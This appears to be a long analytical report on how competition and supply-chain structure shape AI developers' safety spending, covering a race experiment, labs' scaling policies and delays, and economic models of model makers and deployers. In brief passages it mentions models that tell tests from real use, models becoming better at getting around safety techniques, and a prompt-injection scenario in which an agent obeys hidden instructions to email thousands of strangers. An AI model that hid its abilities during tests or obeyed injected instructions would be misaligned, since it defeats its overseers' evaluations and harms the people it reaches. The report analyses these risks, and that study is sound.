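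Human extinction would hurt every firm, whatever its commercial strategy. A smaller disaster may benefit some firms. If a fraudster uses one company's agent to send false payment links, for example, that company's rivals may gain customers. Choi and colleagues accordingly assign liability only to the firm whose system fails, although related faults make it likely that the other firm's system is unsafe too.

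With a component strategy, one fault can spread widely because many deployers build on the same model. Whether the model maker shares the deployers' losses depends on its contracts. On a platform, a failure in one firm's product may hurt the platform owner by driving users away from the other firms' products. With a vertical strategy, more of the damage is likely to stay with the firm whose name is on the product. That firm therefore has a stronger reason to prevent its own failures, but its rivals have less reason to slow down with it.

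A government's response to one firm's accident can harm every firm in the industry. Polborn applies the same model to criminal gangs, each of which gains from being more violent than the others until the violence provokes a crackdown on all of them. Similarly, an AI developer has an interest in its rivals' safety if it expects a serious accident anywhere to bring severe restrictions on the whole industry, even if the accident itself would not harm it.

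## What developers have done under release pressure

The race models predict that developers will cut precautions when rivals are close, but none of them uses data on how people or companies behave in such a race. Some evidence now comes from a laboratory game and from developers' own policies and releases. It suggests that rivals influence safety decisions, though some developers have held back even with competitors close behind.

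### An artificial race

In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han published a direct test, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research, and paired them up, with each person playing a company racing to develop a technology. The main analysis covers 338 of the participants.

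In each round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player who had gone further won 100 points, or the two split the points if they were level.

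A player who won or tied could still lose all their earnings to a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In every group, the payoffs favor choosing Unsafe occasionally. If a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe earns 9 points plus half the prize, for a total of 59. A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins the whole prize and earns 110.4 points if there is no setback. The risk of a setback is one-ninth of the maximum risk, so this player earns about 103 points on average if the maximum is 60%, and 99 if it is 90%.

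This may help explain why the experiment's original hypotheses failed. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance: that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% instead of 60%, and that people who liked gambling would play less safely. They found no significant sign of either. They added the 10% group later, and its players chose Unsafe more often than the others, judging by the paper's regression estimates and the sign of its test statistics. (One caption gives the opposite direction.)

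The more interesting results come from unplanned analyses. Players tended to copy their rivals. After a rival chose Unsafe, a player's odds of doing the same in the next round were about 2.3 times as high. For someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, that means choosing it about 70% of the time. This result is fairly robust, although it narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057) in a model that gives each pair its own baseline.

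The effect of falling behind is much less robust, and the paper's title overstates the evidence for it. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. The estimate is barely significant (p = 0.048) in one model and not significant (p = 0.113) in another that leaves out each player's opening move. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the same estimates instead link a lead to slightly more Unsafe play.

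Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which successful strategies spread. With a maximum risk of 10%, always playing Unsafe did best. At 60%, the best strategy was to open with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% it was to open with Safe and then copy. However, the simulation fits the volunteers' choices best when players respond only weakly to payoffs, so it is limited evidence that they reasoned their way to these strategies.

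Even the copying result is hard to apply to firms. Every volunteer had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much competition increases risk-taking. The rules also made safety slow, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the game leaves out harm to others. An AI developer has lawyers, customers and a board, and it seldom sees a competitor's safety decisions as they happen. The game does offer a plausible mechanism, which is that people may match a rival's risky behaviour even when their own taste for risk predicts little about what they do.

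### Safety policies that mention rivals

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check new models for dangerous abilities, compared with months for earlier models. One GPT-4 tester recalled having six months, while some testers of the later o3 model had less than a week. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

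Both explanations could be true, and the number of days is only a rough measure of how thorough a test is. But there are reasons testing should now take longer. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which can hide dangerous abilities until after release.

Days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which safeguards a dangerous model needs. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." It said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its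 own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

A reasonable argument for such a clause is that strict limits on one model do little to stop a criminal who can use another that is just as capable. The argument is weaker for a model that might cause harm without anyone misusing it, because a second such model adds a danger of its own. The clause shows that OpenAI was prepared to change its safeguards in response to a rival's behaviour, but not that it has done so.

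In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. A footnote in the October 2024 version already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced the pause commitment. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, describes the replacement as nonbinding goals, regular risk reports and some safeguards that Anthropic now presents as "industry-wide recommendations."

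Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* quotes a promise in Anthropic's new policy to delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead." Another newsletter essay, *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, compares the old commitment to a brake and goes slightly too far in concluding that "the brake was gone." The remaining promise applies only while Anthropic believes it is clearly ahead, which is when waiting would hurt it least. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' race model behaves in much the same way, taking only as many precautions as its lead allows.

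Anthropic also cited competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors pressed ahead. The company also argued that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one developer might be unable to meet the strictest requirements without the rest of the industry.

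Both newsletters mention the change alongside Anthropic's valuation, which rose from about $4 billion in 2023 to $380 billion in February 2026. The increase shows how much more Anthropic had to lose by stopping, but not why it changed the policy. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, told Axios that all the labs "succumb to the incentives." He also blamed the labs for those incentives, arguing that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

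These policies are the best evidence that release pressure affects safety decisions, because the developers themselves made rivals a factor in the rules. Reports of rushed tests rely on insiders' guesses about a company's motives.

### Late and missing documents

Several developers have also released models before publishing the safety documents that normally go with them. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, which describes the model and its safety tests, about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without such a document, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished safety policy, then released Grok 4 in July and published the model card in August.

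A model card takes little time to write once the tests are complete. If the tests were done, waiting for the card would have delayed the release by days at most, so the card's lateness looks more like a sign of low priority than another effect of the race. The lateness is more serious if the tests weren't done, and an outsider can't easily tell whether they were.

Google and xAI also own popular products that reach users, so they should find it easier than most developers to wait. Both still published documents late, which suggests that owning distribution is not enough to make a company wait.

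Meanwhile, the number of safety policies has grown. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of advanced AI in 2025, although most such measures are still voluntary. Companies can therefore make more safety commitments while taking longer to show that they have kept them.

### Models that developers held back

Developers have also sometimes taken precautions despite release pressure. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. These companies accepted the burden of adding safeguards even though they were competing with each other.

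In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Mythos model to about 40 organisations because it could find weaknesses in software. Fortune (2026) reported that these organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, could use it only for defensive cybersecurity. The aim was to give defenders a head start. About two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model based on the same technology. IntelliNews' *Anthropic releases public version of its most powerful AI model* reports that its safeguards block high-risk questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to a less capable model. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also tested at length whether users could trick the filters.

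Two months is a long time in this market, but it is hard to say what Anthropic lost by restricting Mythos. Some of the world's largest technology companies were using the model while the public could not. The public release came within days of Anthropic's confidential filing for a stock market listing. Anthropic says new safeguards made the release possible. The timing would also fit a wish to show investors a strong product, and both motives could have played a part.

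OpenAI took a similar approach with its Astra model in September. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI judged that the model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability. The company planned to release Astra broadly but initially limit its most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers. Both labs were willing to withhold the part of a product that worried them most, which costs much less than withholding all of it.

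At about the same time, Anthropic was updating Fable and Mythos in response to complaints about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI that quarter, partly because Astra was impressive. Reducing refusals doesn't necessarily make a model less safe, since many refused requests are harmless. But customers notice refusals immediately and can switch to a competitor, so competition is likely to put more pressure on filters than on precautions that nobody outside the company sees.

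Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that competition can also encourage precautions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Precautions could plausibly spread this way because skilled researchers are scarce, but the evidence is the recollection of an executive whose strategy depends on this effect.

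### What Anthropic told its investors

Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose the risks to their business, so Anthropic's listing documents are a useful check on its public statements. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, explains that the company is legally required to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public-benefit purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites a passage in which Anthropic reports holding back releases and initially restricting access to new models to give its safety work time to catch up.

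The same document disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month while it improved protection against theft of the model's weights. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) notes that the company did not name the model, say when the delay occurred or reveal whether the delay changed the launch schedule. Anthropic did warn that safety measures could slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports.

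Other passages suggest that Anthropic planned to move faster by relying more on its models, even though it expected that it might understand them less well. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve AI and a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals otherwise. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result."

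Gan cites Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety, based on rough labels for a single week. That is lower than in Gan's baseline, which gives safety 5% of all computing power and capability research 50%, making safety about 9% of the research total. Anthropic's estimate is very uncertain, though, because the company manages its computing power as one pool and safety work can also make a model more capable.

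Lawyers write risk factors partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so they tend to list everything that might go wrong. Investors therefore learn little about how often safety has reduced revenue from a statement that it "may" do so. The disclosure that a training run started late is more informative because it describes something the company did.

### Six weeks, or two to three days

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says the main reasons were better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no incident prompted the decision. This may be the same delay that Anthropic disclosed in October, so the two announcements can't safely be counted as separate acts of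 restraint.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead, six weeks is nearly half its lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low.

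The difference arises largely because Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff can keep running experiments and improving existing models while the large training run is on hold. The group therefore estimates that each week of delayed pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by less than half a day. The next product may still reach customers six weeks late, which is probably closer to what Amodei has in mind.

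The delay could also cost Anthropic less than it appears to. Gan notes that the company describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand has historically exceeded what it can supply. If so, chips that are not pretraining a model could serve paying customers or run other research. The delay would postpone revenue from the next model, but serving more customers could immediately offset some of that loss.

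Lifland thinks another of Anthropic's commitments matters more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. This wait applies to each new model, unlike the one-time pretraining delay. The AI Futures Project estimates that continuing this throughout the takeoff period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

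None of these estimates measures the benefit of using the time well. Six weeks of security work could prevent the theft of an AI model even if those weeks barely change when dangerous capabilities arrive. The estimates also come from a forecasting model and have wide uncertainty.

Anthropic's decision to postpone an important training run without any agreement from its rivals counts against the strongest claims about release pressure. In October, Mowshowitz had concluded from the registration statement that the company would not slow the frontier on its own. He later judged, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite near-term disadvantages and sometimes does not. The record supports that view. Anthropic loosened a binding promise in February, restricted a model in April and delayed a training run in November, while competing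 with much the same companies throughout.

### Do safety grades follow strategy?

If a commercial strategy strongly affected safety, companies with the same strategy should resemble each other in safety. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index allows a rough comparison. For its December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight developers based on public documents and companies' survey answers. The table adds each developer's main strategy, judged by the same test as in the first section.

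| Developer | Country | Main strategy | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Component | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | Vertical | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Vertical | C |
| xAI | United States | Vertical | D |
| Meta | United States | Vertical | D |
| Z.ai | China | Component | D |
| DeepSeek | China | Component | D |
| Alibaba | China | Vertical | D− |

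The grades have little relation to strategy. On the usual American scale, where a C is worth 2 points and a D is worth 1, the three component firms average 1.43 and the five vertical firms average 1.40. This comparison depends on classifying Anthropic as a component firm, which was a close call. If Anthropic counts as vertical, the component average falls to 1.0 and the vertical average rises to 1.55. The index does not help assess platform strategies, because none of the eight firms is mainly a platform.

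With just eight firms, only an extreme pattern would be statistically significant. If strategy made no difference, the three component firms would take the top three or bottom three places in 2 of the 56 possible combinations, or 3.6% of the time, which would just pass the usual 5% test. If one of them were a single place outside that pattern, the figure would rise to 7%, which would not pass.

A clear pattern would still be hard to interpret, because these companies differ in many other ways. All three Chinese developers have low grades, and they face different laws and customers from the American ones. Only some of the eight publish their models' weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the three best grades, and Gertz and Kilcrease name the same three as the leaders in capability. Leading labs may be able to afford more safety work, or they may attract more scrutiny from governments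 and the press. They may also publish more, which could raise their grades in an index that relies heavily on public documents.

Following one company as its strategy changes would remove some of these differences. Anthropic is the obvious candidate because it went from owning one layer of the stack in 2024 to owning several in 2026, and weakened its pause commitment over the same period. But its valuation, its rivals' models and the politics of AI regulation also changed, and any of these could explain the weaker commitment just as well.

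## When the model maker and the deployer are different firms

Safety grades apply to whole companies, but a company that sells a component controls only part of the finished product's safety. A model maker can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, and a firm that buys access, such as a furniture shop, can then add its own training, tests and filters. How much each firm spends on safety depends on what it expects the other to do and on who pays for accidents.

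*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses this relationship for one model maker and several competing deployers. The paper is purely theoretical, so it can explain how the incentives interact but not how strong they are in practice.

### Four decisions in order

The model maker moves first, deciding how much safety data to collect. Safety data consists of examples that train a model not to give toxic replies, unqualified advice or help with misconduct. It benefits every deployer that uses the model.

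Each deployer then bargains separately with the model maker over a fee. The two firms split the gain from any deal, and the maker's share, φ, measures its bargaining power. If the talks fail, the deployer runs its business without AI.

Next, each deployer decides how much safety data to collect. A furniture shop might train the model further on past complaints from its customers. This data fits the shop's work better than the maker's data, but it helps no other shop.

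Finally, the deployers compete for customers. Each chooses how much to sell, and prices settle at the level where customers buy that amount. A deployer that sells more also uses the model more and has more accidents. Tsoy assumes that deployers bear all the losses firms suffer from these accidents, through fines or damaged reputations, so the model maker has a reason to prevent accidents only because deployers will pay more for a safer model.

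A deployer's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β.

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b is the extra cost of accidents when there is almost no safety data. The deployer collects k data points and the model maker n, counting the model's baseline safety as one point. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 and discounts the maker's data, which is less relevant to the deployer's work. The higher β is, the faster accidents decline as data accumulates.

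Each data point costs the deployer λ. Let A be the sensitivity of its profit to its costs, or how much profit it gains for each unit by which c falls. If the deployer's total is k + n^ρ = T, one more point saves it βbA/T^(β+1). It stops collecting when that saving equals λ, which gives a target for the total of

(βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

If the maker's data is already worth as much as the deployer's target, the deployer collects nothing. Otherwise it collects enough to make up the difference. With β = 1, the target is √(bA/λ), so it halves if data becomes four times as expensive.

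### Why competing deployers aim high

Suppose five furniture shops sell fairly similar goods, with γ = 0.5. The parameter γ measures how readily customers substitute one shop's goods for another's, from 0 for unrelated goods to 1 for identical ones.

If one shop cuts its cost per sale slightly, its own profit rises by 4.67 on a convenient scale. Its four rivals together lose 2.67 because some of their customers leave, so the industry gains only 2. Customers gain 3 from lower prices. The industry's and customers' gains add up to 5, which is the effect on what Tsoy calls market welfare.

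The sensitivities for the industry, a competing shop and market welfare are therefore in the ratio 2 : 4.67 : 5. With β = 1, the target is proportional to the square root of the sensitivity, so competing shops aim about 53% above the level that maximizes industry profit and about 3% below the level that maximizes market welfare.

A shop counts customers it takes from rivals as a gain, although the industry gains nothing when they move. The shop also ignores the benefit to customers. In this example, the two errors nearly cancel. If the goods were closer substitutes, with γ at 0.8, the shops would aim about 9% above the level that maximizes welfare.

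This view of competition is more encouraging than the one in most of the race models, because deployers here pay for their own accidents and safety work costs them money without delaying their product.

### Why the model maker collects too little

To see the model maker's side, suppose that a data point costs each of the five shops $40 but costs the maker only $1, perhaps because it can generate data automatically. Each shop has a target of 200. With ρ at 0.5, the maker's data is worth the square root of its quantity. The maker charges a subscription and has half the bargaining power. (The dollar amounts and the target are invented.)

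The maker collects 2,500 points, which are worth 50 to each shop, and each shop collects the other 150 itself. The industry as a whole would do best if the maker collected 10,000 points, worth 100 to each shop. The maker would spend $7,500 more, but the shops would save $2,000 each, or $10,000 altogether.

The maker stops at a quarter of the data the industry as a whole would choose, because it pays for all of the data and recovers only half of what the data saves the shops. At 2,500 points, one more would cost the maker $1 and save the shops $2 in total, of which the maker would recover $1 in fees. The industry as a whole would gain from more data until the last point saved the shops only $1, which takes four times as much data when ρ is 0.5.

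If the maker collected 10,000 points, it would end up $2,500 worse off and the shops $5,000 better off, so the shops could afford to cover its loss. But no shop offers to, because each bargains alone over its own fee after the maker has collected the data.

The finished agents are just as safe despite this shortfall, because every shop still reaches its target of 200. But the industry wastes money, because five shops each pay for work the maker could have done once.

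The type of fee also matters. If the maker charges by the token, a small unit of text, each dollar of fees costs a shop about $1.17, because a higher cost per sale also loses it customers. The maker can then recover less of the benefit from its data, so it collects only about 18% as much data as the industry would choose.

The maker's shortfall can affect safety when the maker has many customers. In the next table, the number of shops changes, but the other assumptions, including the subscription, stay the same.

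| Shops | Each shop's target | Worth of the maker's data to each shop | Total for the finished agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 50 | 200 |
| 10 | 161 | 100 | 161 |
| 20 | 123 | 145 | 145 |

When more shops share the market, each sells less, so it gains less from lowering its cost per sale and sets a lower target. The maker collects more because it can charge more customers for the same data. With twenty shops, the maker's data exceeds the shops' target, so they collect none. The agents' safety then depends on the maker alone, which collects 145, well below the 173 that would maximize market welfare.

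So competition among deployers raises safety relative to what would suit the industry, but adding more deployers can still lower it.

Tsoy argues that having several model makers would not change these results much. A deployer that could switch suppliers would negotiate a lower fee, but an extra data point would be worth as much to the maker as before. However, this extension has deployers choose a supplier before the makers invest in safety, so no maker can win customers with a safer model. If several makers divided the deployers among them, each would also have fewer customers to charge for its data, which by the paper's formula should reduce how much data it collects.

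### How a weak rule can backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) conclude in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a weak rule that applies only to deployers can make the finished product less safe than having no rule at all.

The basic version of the game has one model maker and one deployer. The maker brings the technology to a certain level of safety, and the deployer can raise that level. Safer products earn more revenue, and the firms agree in advance how to share it. Each firm's cost rises with the square of the improvement it makes, so large improvements are disproportionately expensive.

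In the simplest case, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each firm's cost equals the square of its improvement. Suppose the firms share revenue equally. Without a rule, each improves safety by 0.25, bringing the final level to 0.50. Each firm receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a profit of about 0.19.

Now a regulator requires the deployer's product to reach a safety level of at least 0.49, slightly below its current 0.50. The maker can stop investing in safety, because the deployer must do whatever is necessary to comply. Doing all the work costs the deployer 0.240, and its share of the revenue is 0.245, so it stays in business with almost no profit. The maker also receives 0.245 and spends nothing, so its profit rises from 0.19 to 0.245. The product's safety falls to 0.49.

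A lower floor can reduce safety by more. With equal shares, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety. A floor of 0.38, for example, would cut it from 0.50 to 0.38. Below that range the maker earns more by continuing to invest, and above it the rule increases safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that there is always some range of floors that reduces safety in this kind of game, provided both firms receive part of the revenue.

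In another version, the firms can renegotiate their shares under the 0.49 rule. The maker then does half the safety work but takes about 88% of the revenue, leaving the deployer with no profit. Safety is again 0.49.

Rules for both firms can work much better. If the maker must reach 0.5 and the deployer 1, safety doubles from its original level and each firm's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.25. Both firms would gain from agreeing to this without a regulator, but the maker could not rely on the deployer to keep its side. Once the maker reached 0.5, the deployer would earn more by adding its usual 0.25 and stopping at 0.75. The rule makes the agreement enforceable, which may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

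Laufer and colleagues found both effects again when they simulated nearly 50,000 versions of a game in which firms also invest in performance. The games are still highly simplified, and the prediction has not yet been tested against any regulator's experience.

### Why the two theories disagree

In Tsoy's theory, a weak rule for deployers does not backfire. Deployers have a target for total safety data and already make up the difference if the maker collects less, so a rule that demands less than their target changes nobody's behaviour.

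The deployer in Laufer and colleagues' game has no such target and, without a rule, adds 0.25 whatever the maker does. A maker that cuts back therefore ends up with a less safe product and loses revenue. A rule can remove that penalty by forcing the deployer to make up the difference.

The timing of the deal also matters. In Tsoy's theory, the firms negotiate fees after the maker has invested, so a maker that leaves more work to deployers has to accept a lower fee. In the other game, the firms fix their shares before the maker invests, and the maker does not have to compensate the deployer for its extra costs. Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the other paper's simpler cost function and its treatment of competition and bargaining.

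Real deployers probably vary. A bank that tests a model until it meets an internal standard behaves much like the deployers with a target. A small shop that only switches on a standard filter is closer to the deployer that always adds the same amount. If so, weak rules are more likely to backfire where most deployers are small and can't measure safety well.

### Regulating one side or both

The five shops with a target of 200 also illustrate Tsoy's results on regulation. A legal minimum of 150 changes nothing, while a minimum of 220 makes every shop collect 20 more points. The model maker does not cut back in response.

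Requiring the maker to collect 10,000 points instead of 2,500 saves the industry $2,500 overall but makes the agents no safer, because the shops collect less themselves. The agents would become safer only if the maker had to collect more than 40,000 points. Very strict requirements could also lead deployers to give up on AI or the maker to leave the market.

Higher fines for accidents would make deployers raise their safety targets. But moving some of the existing liability from deployers to the model maker would not change safety, because the maker would recover the cost through its fees.

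On balance, the two papers make a reasonable case for regulating both the model maker and the deployer. Under Laufer and colleagues' assumptions, a minimum safety standard for the maker stops it from leaving all the work to the deployer. Under Tsoy's assumptions, the same minimum reduces duplicated work, while a sufficiently high minimum for deployers makes the agents safer. A regulator that could bind only deployers would do better to set a demanding standard than a token one. Both papers assume that a regulator can measure safety and enforce the standard, which is difficult for current AI systems.

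There are also practical reasons for the two firms to divide the work. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model maker cannot foresee every risk that arises once a deployer connects the model to particular tools. But the maker can more reliably prevent the model from reproducing sensitive training data than deployers could if each had to build its own safeguard.

### Harm that the firms do not count

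The finding that competing shops come within 3% of the best level for market welfare has a major limitation, because market welfare includes customers' gains from cheaper goods but not the harm accidents do to them.

An appendix to Tsoy's paper adds customers' uncompensated losses to the analysis. If these are as large as the shops' own losses from accidents and fall just as quickly with more safety data, the welfare sensitivity in the five-shop example rises from 5 to 9, and the shops' target is 28% too low instead of 3%. Losses to strangers, such as people who receive a false payment link from a shop's agent, would widen the gap further.

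A safer agent lowers the shop's costs and so increases its sales. If training cannot prevent all harm, higher sales mean more of the harm that remains. Tsoy therefore finds that counting harm to customers does not always raise the best level of safety investment, though it does when training can prevent most of the harm.

The theory covers ordinary errors, which become steadily rarer as safety data accumulates. It explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, whose likelihood might not fall in the same gradual way. A deployer also cannot lose more than it owns, so it would have too little reason to guard against a disaster that did far more damage than that. The theory does not include release dates, so it does not address release pressure either.

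It also assumes deployers know how safe the model is. A deployer can make up the difference between the maker's data and its own target only if it can measure that difference.

### How responsibility can fall between firms

Each firm in a supply chain may know about only part of the risk. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that the firms using a system best understand what they will use it for, but may not know about weaknesses that its developers have found.

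Suppose a model maker knows that its model is vulnerable to prompt injection, meaning it sometimes follows instructions hidden in a message. The company that sells the harness assumes the model will ignore such instructions and lets the agent send emails. The furniture shop assumes its two suppliers have checked that their products work safely together. All three may have tested their own part, yet a fraudster can make the agent email thousands of strangers.

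*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) argues that current tests often miss such problems because they examine either the model or the finished application and neglect how the components between them interact. Testing the finished application would catch some of these interactions, but a small firm is unlikely to know which ones to look for.

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) observes that no single firm makes the combination of parts in an agent. Everyone who uses the combination benefits from a safety test, but the firm that runs the test pays for it. The paper concludes that, in an open market for agents, each firm's rational choice is to spend nothing on such tests unless regulation requires them.

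Suppose a test of one model with one payment tool costs $50,000 and would save each of 20 shops $10,000. The test would save $200,000 in total, but no shop would pay for it alone. This supports the paper's argument, although "nothing" is too strong as a general conclusion. A large retailer that expected to save $60,000 would run the test. A supplier that could charge the shops half of their savings would also run it, because it would collect $100,000. The testing gap is probably widest where many small deployers use the same combination and no supplier knows that they do.

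External harm weakens the incentive further. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a party not exposed to the losses tends to invest too little in prevention.

When more firms are involved, it is harder to work out which of them could have prevented an accident. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, used more than 13,000 public documents to identify relationships among about 9,700 organisations. They argue that such a map can help regulators find where in the chain a rule would be most effective. But public documents omit private contracts, which may be the only record of which firm agreed to test what.

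### What agent builders disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* offers some evidence on how much firms tell each other and the public. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched public information, as of 31 December 2025, for eight kinds of safety information about each of 30 prominent agents. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 items.

The gaps were largest for agents that businesses use to automate their work, with 66% of the safety information missing, compared with 60% for agents that operate a web browser and 44% for chat products. The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and there was no information about outside testing for 23 of the agents.

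In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer says that many companies report on the language model but reveal little about how safe the resulting agent is. A deployer also needs information about the agent, because its tools, memory and permissions affect what it can do. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* classes 13 of the indexed agents as highly autonomous, but the developers of only four of these disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself.

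These omissions make it harder for a deployer to compensate for a model's weaknesses, as Tsoy's theory predicts it will. But the omissions do not prove that nobody ran the tests. A software vendor may share results privately with large customers, and Staufer and colleagues did not run their own tests of the agents. They invited every developer to correct their findings, but received substantive comments on only four agents.

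Most of the agents also depend on the same few suppliers. The agents rely mainly on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, except for products by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Chinese developers, which run their own models. This concentration raises the risk of shared faults, but it gives each model maker more customers to help pay for its safety work and leaves outside evaluators with fewer models to examine. Nine of the 30 agents let customers choose among models from different suppliers, which should make it easier for customers to leave an unsafe model if they can tell that it is unsafe.

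HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, is an example of divided responsibility. HubSpot supplies templates and connects them to OpenAI's models, but it cannot anticipate every use. The customer fills in the templates and decides which actions need human approval, without being able to inspect how the model works. Staufer and colleagues describe the resulting agent as a "joint product" of HubSpot and its customer. HubSpot says that a security company tried to break into the product, but has not published the methods or results.

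Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that this lack of knowledge can sometimes lead to better protection. A firm that cannot inspect a model has good reason to limit what the model can do. Breeze agents mostly work with a company's internal databases and tools, which restricts the damage they can cause outside it. The furniture shop's $200 limit on refunds works whichever model the shop uses.

If splitting the work between firms blurs responsibility, agents should come with better safety information when one firm makes both the model and the agent. The index partly supports this. The four agents with their own safety evaluations (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) all come from firms that train the underlying model. Claude Code was the only agent with public information in all eight safety categories.

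However, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also large, closely watched companies that publish more about safety in general. Owning both the model and the agent evidently does not guarantee openness, since Moonshot, a Chinese developer that trains its own models, disclosed only one of the eight kinds of information. It tied for last place with Manus, an agent from a company that does not run its own model.

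Comparing two OpenAI products avoids some of these differences between companies. OpenAI published a detailed safety evaluation of ChatGPT Agent, which it offers directly to users. It also sells AgentKit, a set of tools that other businesses use to build agents. Staufer and colleagues list AgentKit among the products that generally make guardrails optional and provide little information about built-in protections. OpenAI makes the models in both cases, so the difference may depend more on which company is accountable to the user. It may also arise because an agent is hard to evaluate before a customer has designed it.

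## When one firm owns the whole stack

Supporters of a vertical strategy can argue that a single accountable owner takes better care of an AI product than a chain of suppliers does. A firm that owns the model, the harness and the product bears the losses from failures in all three. It can see where a fault began, repair it without negotiating with a supplier, and keep whatever it earns from being safer. *Concentrating Intelligence* lists better quality control as a benefit of vertical integration. It also lists lower prices, because a single owner adds one profit margin, while separate firms would each add their own.

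### Whose losses the owner counts

An integrated firm is both supplier and deployer, so it cannot leave an accident for the other to deal with. It also doesn't have the incentive to underinvest in safety data that a separate model maker has when deployers keep part of the benefit.

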